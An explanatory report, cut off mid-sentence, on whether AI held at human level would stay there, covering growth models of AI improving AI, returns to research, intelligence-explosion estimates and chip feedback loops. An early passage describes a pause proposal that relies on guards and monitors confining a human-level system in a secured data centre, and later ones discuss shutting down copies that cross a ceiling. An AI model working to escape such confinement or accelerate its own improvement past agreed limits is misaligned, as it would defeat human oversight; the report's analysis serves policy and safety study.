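# Whether AI held at human level would stay there

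## What a plateau at human level is, and three ways it could be stable

Human-level AI does most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled human professionals. A plateau at human level is a period in which the most capable AI systems stay at about that level, either because progress stops by itself or because people hold them there. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on such a plateau lasting for years.

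The reason for stopping at human level comes from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people intend. Aligning systems far more capable than any person may take an enormous amount of research, and human-level AI could do much of it. OpenAI's plan, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes it, was to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it to align stronger systems. Mistakes should also be easier to undo at human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, until 2040. In the essay's account, safety during the pause rests mainly on confinement, because guards and monitors could, with enough care, keep a system as able as the best humans inside a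 secured data centre, while the same measures would fail against superintelligence. Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), reports similar reasons from people who want to wait for human level before pausing, though Dickens expects a pause to be harder by then.

Writers define "human level" differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets it at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, while the AI Futures Project would pause near the level of the very best people. The choice matters because the median person cannot do AI research. A system that matched the median in every skill would add little to AI development, while one that matched skilled professionals could do AI research from the day it existed.

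Real AI systems compare better with people in some skills than in others. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, yet current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive settings. Researchers call this profile "jagged". A jagged system that reaches human level in its weakest skills will be far above human level in its strongest.

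"Human level" also describes the quality of an AI's work, not the quantity. Developers can run as many copies of a finished model as their chips allow, and run them faster than humans think. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster as chips improve, and find it hard to deny that together they would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy got smarter. So the ability of each copy could plateau while their combined output grew rapidly.

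### What goes into a more capable model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. A training run sets the weights. Chips run the network on an example, such as a sentence with its next word hidden, measure the error in its guess, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

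Post-training then makes the model more useful. Developers train it further on hand-picked examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. This stage used to take less computing power than pre-training. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year the stages after pre-training have begun to match it in computing power, and sometimes exceed it. When training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

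Progress from one model to a better one draws on six inputs. Three of them are uses of compute, which is short for computing power:

- Training compute builds the model itself: the months of chip time behind the final version of GPT-4.5, for example.
- Experiment compute tests ideas beforehand, as when a team trains twenty small models to find out which of twenty recipes learns fastest.
- Inference compute runs a finished model, whether one copy is answering a question or a thousand copies are writing code overnight.
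- Research labour is the thinking and engineering: someone has to propose the twenty recipes and interpret the results. Human-level AI could do this too.
- Algorithms are the methods, such as a rule for adjusting weights that reaches the same ability in half the chip time.
- Data is the material a model learns from, including web pages, solved mathematics problems and records of earlier attempts at a task.

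Final training runs get most of the attention but take a small share of what AI companies spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial data, basic research and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but all three imply that a rule limiting only the size of the largest training run would leave most research compute unrestricted. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the research group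 behind these estimates.

Better algorithms do the same job as extra chips, so analysts often multiply the two into a single quantity, effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing and improving, the factor of 3 would on paper remain, and over five years it would multiply effective compute by 243. Whether algorithms would keep improving that fast in practice is far from clear, because the efficiency gains of the past decade came while researchers had more chips to experiment on every year.

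### Three meanings of "stable"

People who argue about whether a human-level plateau would be stable may mean any of three things by "stable".

A *self-limiting* plateau needs no enforcement. The best systems stop improving even though companies keep buying chips and paying researchers. A *capped* plateau lasts only as long as somebody limits certain inputs, for instance through a treaty on chips. In a *self-correcting* plateau, if one system rises somewhat above the ceiling, ability at the frontier falls back to it.

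A plateau is like a ball at rest, with rolling standing for progress. In a bowl, the ball rests without help and rolls back after a push, so the plateau is both self-limiting and self-correcting. On a slope, the plateau is capped, because the ball stays put only while a wedge holds it and keeps rolling if it slips past. On a hilltop, the ball rests without help, but one small push sends it away for good, so the plateau is self-limiting but not self-correcting.

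Progress could stop by itself if each round of self-improvement added much less than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which results grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose an AI spends 1,000 units of work on improving itself. Its return is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908. If it adds that return to the original work and tries again, the return is 6.915. Another round changes this by less than one hundred-thousandth, so the AI could repeat the process forever and its return would stay at about 6.915.

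That arithmetic gives no reason for progress to stop at human level in particular. The "abstraction barrier", one of the obstacles that Genewein and colleagues discuss, would give one. Today's models learn mostly from what people have produced, so they may inherit human concepts without the ability to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton would be most unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, though no full-scale test has settled this. Even if the barrier is real, they think it might stop individual systems near human level while large groups of them went well beyond, and they judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely for such groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration by 2030 as plausible and finds little consensus among experts on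 which is most likely.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that supports the capped kind of plateau. It concerns the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. In the model, algorithms improve because companies invest in compute, and the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute stops growing, so does the horizon. This is a clear case for a capped plateau, but much of it rests on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute investment in this way, which rules out runaway progress from software alone before any data are considered. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the model, but because they grew together,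 it is hard to tell what either would do without the other.

The self-correcting kind looks hardest to get, because AI has no natural force that would pull ability back down. Weights do not decay, and people do not forget a published algorithm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. Only people could bring the frontier back to the ceiling, by finding the offending system and shutting down every copy before others build on it. Law-abiding companies would also cross the ceiling if a new training method got more ability out of the permitted compute.

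Someone can consistently believe in one kind of stability and reject another. An economist might expect AI to improve for as long as spending on chips rises, but also expect a worldwide freeze on chips to stop the improvement. A security official might agree with both claims and think that a single stolen model would end the plateau. Two people who disagree about whether human-level AI would "stay there" may therefore be talking about different kinds of stability.

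### The argument that it would not hold, and the argument that it would

The case for instability goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky quotes. Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

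Good began with a machine already far above people, whereas a plateau begins with one level with them. The argument needs some extra steps to cover that case:

1. Human-level AI can do AI research about as well as the professionals who built it.
2. Developers can run many fast copies, so research labour multiplies soon after the first such system appears.
3. More research labour produces better algorithms, even if nobody adds a single chip.
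4. Better algorithms make the next systems better researchers, or more numerous ones, by enough that each round of improvement is at least as large as the one before.
5. So AI leaves human level behind at a growing speed, and a cap on chips does not prevent it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defends the later steps cautiously, arguing that software progress alone "could plausibly" bring faster and faster advances on fixed hardware. The speed depends entirely on the claim that rounds of improvement do not shrink. Yudkowsky borrows a version of this claim from the philosopher David Chalmers, the "proportionality thesis", on which a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's passage does not quantify this relationship.

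A plateau can end with much less than an explosion, however. If the rounds of improvement shrink slowly, or AI only adds a steady push to research, ability still climbs above human level, but more slowly. A plateau would also end in Yudkowsky's middle case, the "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up ordinary economic growth with no sudden leap by any one system.

The case for stability starts from the other inputs:

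1. Better algorithms come from testing ideas as well as having them, and tests use compute.
2. Extra thinking is a poor replacement for missing tests, so once research labour is plentiful, compute sets the pace.
3. Easy ideas go first, and each further gain takes more research than the last.
4. Compute depends on chips, factories and electricity, which take time to build and which governments can find and limit.
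5. So if governments cap compute when AI reaches human level, progress slows until ability hardly changes.

This argument supports a capped plateau. Without the fourth premise, it could support a self-limiting plateau, but only if ideas run out so fast that growing compute cannot make up for it. It does not support a self-correcting plateau. The two arguments differ on whether research labour can improve algorithms with few experiments, and on how quickly the returns to research fall. Someone could accept every claim about how capable and numerous the AI researchers would be and still side with stability on those two points.

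Slower progress also does not necessarily mean that AI hardly changes. If a freeze on chips cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, most people would call that a drastic slowdown, but ten years at the slower rate would still multiply effective compute by about 58.

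## How AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement

Whether AI moves past human level depends largely on whether each round of self-improvement is larger or smaller than the last. Most recent attempts to predict what happens when AI improves AI start from a standard model in economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth.

### The model with human researchers

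Let A stand for the level of AI software. If A doubles, developers can do the same work with half the computing power. Let L stand for research labour, meaning the number of researchers at work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the model's central equation as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how much A rises per year. On the right, δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The argument about plateaus depends on the other two Greek letters.

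λ (lambda) captures the loss from working in parallel. Two researchers may try the same idea without knowing it, and large teams spend time coordinating, so doubling the researchers less than doubles the progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ at 1 there is no loss. With λ at 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). The standard model assumes that λ is at most 1.

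β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is the yearly rise in A as a fraction of A. Dividing the equation by A gives

growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers produce falls by a factor of 2^β. It halves at β = 1 and drops by about 30% at β = 0.5.

A fixed group of researchers therefore cannot keep growth steady. Suppose β is 1 and software starts by improving threefold a year, which is roughly the recent pace for AI algorithms. If nobody joined or left the field, A would rise by the same amount each year and reach about 12 after ten years. If it had kept tripling, it would have reached about 59,000. Fields run by humans have avoided this slowdown by adding people.

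When L grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth too, at the point where the extra labour exactly cancels the extra difficulty. There, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to research, r:

r = λ/β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

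### AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With δ and C fixed, only A can change the growth rate, and the sign of λ−β decides which way. If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds researchers faster than it uses up easy ideas, and progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows. If the two are equal, software keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. Since λ > β is the same condition as r > 1, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same threshold.

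Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this with an imaginary AI in Forethought's 2025 paper on software intelligence explosions. The AI writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed less than doubles each time. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

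The letter "r" has at least three meanings in work on this subject. In this report it always means returns to research, λ/β. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts computing power for experiments as a second research input, which reduces the weight of labour by a factor α, so its r is λα/β. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under all three definitions, so it is easy to miss that they give different values away from 1. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, returns to research are 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

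A worked example shows how much r matters. Set λ to 0.7, start A at 1, and suppose that software grows at a rate of 3 per year when AI takes over. A threefold yearly improvement is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, so the example begins at a bit under three times that pace. (Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. That is a rate of about 1.8.) The solution is

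A = [1 + 3(β−λ)t]^(1/(β−λ))

where t is the time in years. When β equals λ, it becomes A = e^(3t).

| r | β | Exponent on A | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | Growth rate after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.05 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 20 | 8,100 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 98 | infinite at 1.7 years | 7.5 |

At r = 0.4 the exponent is almost zero, so A climbs in nearly a straight line. Its growth rate drops below 1.1 in under seven months, and after three years software is about nine times as efficient, compared with 27 times if efficiency had tripled every year. Full automation therefore gives a short burst of fast progress, then progress slower than today's. At r = 0.7 the burst lasts nearly two years before the growth rate drops to 1.1, and by then A has risen about 28-fold.

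Changing the starting growth rate changes only how long each result takes to arrive. If growth began at 6 per year, every result in the table would arrive in half the time. λ also affects the timing, even when r is fixed. Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, averages from historical data on three areas of AI research. Those values give an r of about 1.4, as in the last row of the table, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before, compared with 87% in that row. They calculate that progress would speed up tenfold in about a year and a half. With λ at 0.7, and the same r and starting pace, that speedup would take about two and a half years. A λ of 1.40 is odd on the standard interpretation, because it implies that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they get in one another's way.

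Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A will really become infinite, as it does in the last row. He treats the date when this happens as a sign that some effect missing from the equation must take over before then. One such effect is the time each round of improvement takes, which would have to shrink towards zero for growth to reach infinity. The rates in the table are also well above the growth of a few percent a year that, according to Chan and colleagues, researchers have used to check models of this kind.

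### A fizzle is not a plateau

If r is below 1, a case people often call a "fizzle", the equation does not imply that AI would stay at about human level.

A plateau that holds by itself has to pass a test. At the ceiling, dA/dt must be zero, or A will move away from it. Just above the ceiling, dA/dt must be negative, so that a system which gets past it falls back. This is the ball in the bowl. Ord gives a standard example of an equation with a plateau, the logistic curve, which biologists use for animal populations:

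dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k sets the speed of growth and K is the ceiling. When A equals K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The growth rate is −0.11kK when A is 10% above K, so A shrinks, and +0.09kK when A is 10% below, so A grows. A population behaves this way because overcrowding kills animals.

The research equation has no term like that. It multiplies δ, L^λ and a power of A. All three are positive as long as somebody is doing research, so A always rises, however large β is. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can never halt the climb in this model, and puts this down to the simple form of the equation. Growth is zero only if research stops entirely, and then it is zero at every level, so a system that had already climbed above the line would stay there.

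How far A climbs depends on how low r is. In the worked example, ten years of research makes software about 2,150 times as efficient at r = 0.7, about 27 times at r = 0.4, and only 2.3 times at r = 0.1. Even after a century at r = 0.1, the gain would be 3.3 times, which most people would call a plateau. To keep the ten-year gain below tenfold from the same start, r would have to be under about 0.29. So the claim that a plateau will hold while research continues is much stronger than the claim that there will be no explosion.

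Eth and Davidson give a similar warning based on a faster case, in which the first doubling takes one month. At r = 0.7, with no loss from parallel work, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They guess that the most powerful AI systems now improve by roughly this much each year from all causes, including new hardware and higher spending. But in this case the improvement would happen with hardware held fixed, and in systems already able to automate AI research. They say any plan to pause AI at around that point should allow for this improvement.

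Real software must have a ceiling, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert. Davidson and Houlden add this ceiling to the model by hand. Every time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, so that r reaches zero and growth stops when software can improve no further. They estimate that the ceiling lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, a range they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

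The equation does not require the ceiling to be that high. Ord lists several obstacles that could stop an explosion much earlier, such as the limits of neural networks, gaps in the training data, or some weakness in the AI that started the process. The "abstraction barrier" that Genewein and colleagues discuss would be a ceiling of this kind. Still, Eth and Davidson have a good argument against a ceiling at human level. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is no particular reason to expect the first to be the cleverest possible. People also differ a great deal in ability, so human minds do not seem to be at a limit.

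Eth and Davidson suggest that the public might demand restrictions when AI progress seems too fast and support relaxing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns during COVID-19. This could keep growth close to the otherwise unlikely case of r = 1. Progress would then be steadier, but AI ability would keep rising. Keeping ability at a fixed level would require people to respond to how capable the systems are, rather than how fast they are improving.

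### What A counts and what it leaves out

So far A has meant efficiency. Ord says the model therefore describes an "efficiency explosion", not really an intelligence explosion. Read literally, A = 78 means that the same chips run 78 times as many AI researchers, each as able as before.

Efficiency can also buy ability. Chan and colleagues separate two kinds:

- Inference efficiency is the saving in computing power when a finished model runs. If it doubles, the company can run twice as many copies, and L = C·A follows directly.
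- Training efficiency is the saving in computing power needed to build a model of a given ability. If it doubles, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips.

With training efficiency, L = C·A holds only if a more capable model is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". This weakens the evidence, because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, while the feedback loop is clearest for inference efficiency. Nobody knows how similar the two values of r are.

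Davidson and Houlden handle the problem by converting better models into an equivalent number of copies of the old one. They count a better model as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of copies, based on small machine-learning experiments (about 1.7) and studies of human productivity (about 2.5). The conversion keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough extra researchers can always substitute for better ones, which may not be true for some problems. As Chan and colleagues say, even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for measuring all research in a single unit of efficiency.

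Even with a good measure of ability, whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. When a chess program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year, so the same progress is steady on one scale and exponential on the other. Growth to infinity depends less on the scale, since a logarithm goes to infinity whenever the original quantity does. Scale matters for the plateau because the gap between "AI at human level" and "AI well above it" is a gap in ability, and a tenfold rise in A may be a large step or a small one.

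Some abilities may hardly improve as A grows. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that performance on tasks without such a check might level off even with unlimited effective compute. If so, even explosive growth in A could leave AI much better at some tasks than others.

### The claim that full automation would be enough

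Eth and Davidson apply the model to AI that can do every task in AI research and development, which they call AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA). They give a three-part argument that such systems could set off a "software intelligence explosion", or runaway progress with a fixed supply of chips.

The chips that trained a model can run a huge number of copies of it afterwards, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

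This assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as current models do, but it might need more. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the compute required to fall soon afterwards, as software gets more efficient. If they are right, high compute requirements at the start would delay the surge of labour but not prevent it.

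The feedback loop needs r to be above 1 on fixed hardware. Most measured values are above 1, but their margins of error are wide and they come from years when the supply of chips was growing. The ceiling also has to be far enough away for the acceleration to matter.

Eth and Davidson conclude that an intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and social factors do not intervene. They say months-long training runs and too few chips for experiments could get in the way, but they think there are plausible ways around both. The argument from the number of AI researchers looks much the strongest, since it depends only on AI being able to do the work at a tolerable price.

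Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with different values for r, the ceiling, the initial speed-up and the loss from parallel work. They assume that full automation first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it has recently been, with a middle value of 8. In about 60% of runs, software alone delivers more than three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it delivers more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

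The scenario includes no pauses to check safety, assess legal risk or let people understand what the AI has done. So the 60% describes what might happen on fixed hardware if nobody tried to slow the research itself, not the chance that a deliberate plateau would fail. It is still useful to anyone who hopes that a freeze on chips will be enough.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how long they take:

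- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after the main training run can be much quicker.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Factories need months to adopt a new technology, and printing as many chips as already exist takes about another year.
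- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and also do the mining, transport and construction behind them. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over these loops in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have complete access to their own work to learn from. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

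The slower loops are also more likely to accelerate once they start. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the chance of accelerating progress at 50% for the software loop alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. The last figure is high because, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many again without any new ideas. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

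In the equation, the two chip loops raise C. If C grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r/(1−r) times the hardware growth rate even when r is below 1, instead of slowing towards zero. If the stock of computing power doubles every year, software improves about 1.6-fold a year at r = 0.4 and about fivefold a year at r = 0.7. If the hardware stops growing, both rates begin to fall. A freeze on chips therefore has a large effect if r is below 1, and much less if r is above 1, because the software loop can then accelerate without new chips.

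A slowdown in software progress may be temporary. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Progress later picks up again, slowly at first and eventually very fast, as AI takes over chip design and production. Between the two bursts, people might think AI had reached a natural plateau.

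## Why more AI researchers do not always make a better model

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI uses an example to show the problem with measuring all research labour in a single unit, as the growth equation does. If the equation were right, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A big class of first-years could certainly run more experiments, but another thousand students would not help much if none of them could tell which experiments were worth running.

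Copies of an AI raise the same problem, so Tadepalli divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Doubling efficiency is like doubling the number of students, while raising capability is like teaching the students something they couldn't do before.

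### Research as tasks that depend on each other

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do all but a share, H. A developer has L human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of X more on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, which means the scarcest work limits research output.

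The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, which is close to the values economists use. If the developer divides people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, total research output R, measured in human researchers, follows from

1/R = (1−H)²/X + H²/L

Suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI can do half of them instantly. The people can then all work on the other half, with twice as many on each task. Half the work at twice the speed takes a quarter of the time, so research goes four times as fast. Adding more AI researchers cannot make it any faster.

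For a developer with 1,000 human researchers, output in human researchers comes to:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10,000 AI researchers | 1 million AI researchers | 100 million AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 93,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 930,000 | 9.1 million |
| 99.9% | 11,000 | 1 million | 91 million |

The top row shows efficiency improving without capability. The number of AI researchers rises ten-thousandfold, but output rises by 10% because people have become the bottleneck, which economists call a Baumol effect. For any σ below 1, output cannot exceed L/H^(1/(1−σ)).

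The first column shows what happens when AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to output, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. Eventually AI does so little on each task that people go back to helping with tasks AI can do. Output then equals L + X, here 11,000, however capable the AI is. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because when the number of chips is fixed, only efficiency gains add AI researchers.

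The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar set-up for research in every field. Jones notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding economics has not sped up comparably. An earlier study Jones co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found that tasks complement each other in all of them, and in the median field about as strongly as σ = 0.5 implies. However, that study looked at differences between people rather than machines, and Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI and human labour in AI research.

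Jones also calculates how much infinitely good AI could speed up research when σ is 0.5 and machines already account for a third of the budget. Progress would be at most 4 times as fast if AI did a quarter of the tasks people now do, and at most 225 times as fast if it did 90% of them. So how many tasks AI can do may matter far more than how well it does them.

### The two conditions

The model then lets the level of AI technology, A, drive both kinds of progress. When A rises by 1%, AI labour X rises by η% (eta) and the human-only share H falls by μ% (mu). Research still raises A through the growth equation, with λ for the loss from parallel work and β for how fast ideas get harder to find. With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

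efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, measured in doublings of AI labour. The capability returns are measured in doublings of the human bottleneck, L/H^(1/(1−σ)).

In the long run, the smaller of the two returns limits the pace of progress. If capability returns were 3 and efficiency returns 0.8, progress would slow down as it does in the standard model at r = 0.8, because AI could do ever more tasks but would have too few copies to do them. If the numbers were reversed, there would be plenty of copies, but they would have to wait for people to do the tasks AI could not.

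In this model, AI never takes over all of research, because the human-only share, H, keeps shrinking without reaching zero. An explosion is still possible because the bottleneck loosens faster than H shrinks. At σ = 0.5, each halving of H quadruples the maximum research output. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which also models other research sectors and the wider economy, similarly finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

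### What recent data imply

Tadepalli tests whether the conditions hold by dividing the growth rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of research labour. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

Tadepalli measures efficiency growth by averaging four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which gives a 3.2-fold gain per year after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half is split among three estimates. Two measure training efficiency, for language models and image classifiers, and the third counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which gives 9% a year. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the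 growth in staff, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The human-only share is the share of working hours that goes to the longer tasks. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks on which the evaluation organisation METR timed skilled people. On this data, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of their growth to software and the rest to bigger training runs. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

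All six inputs to these estimates are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for them 200,000 times and checked both conditions each time.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion happens in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws.

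The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occur in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The capability estimate rests on little data. The 60% figure depends on the 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Capability returns would have been about 1.4 if Tadepalli had fitted the curve to every task over one hour, or if σ were 0, meaning that no task can make up for another. With both changes, they would have been about 0.5. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

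I also find the link between length and difficulty doubtful.

An AI that can write code for days may still lack the judgement to choose which project to pursue, even though that choice may take an expert ten minutes. The first-year students lacked the same sort of judgement.

The model's largest omission is compute for anything other than running AI researchers. It leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for testing ideas would stop an explosion. Tadepalli gives a growth rate for research inputs that includes experiment compute, which is about a third higher than the rate for staff alone. Using that higher rate would cut efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The model also leaves out training compute, so it assumes that better algorithms keep producing more capable models however small the training runs stay.

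Within a single task, the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Once AI can choose research directions at all, the model lets a thousand AIs that choose poorly replace one that chooses well, so Radford's problem recurs on a smaller scale. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole, but acknowledges that the model cannot represent an explosion driven by better-than-human research judgement.

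### Measuring the loop without listing the tasks

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make fewer assumptions about how research works. They ask how strongly each part of the process responds to the others, and describe two loops:

- In the self-feedback loop, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
- In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

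They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

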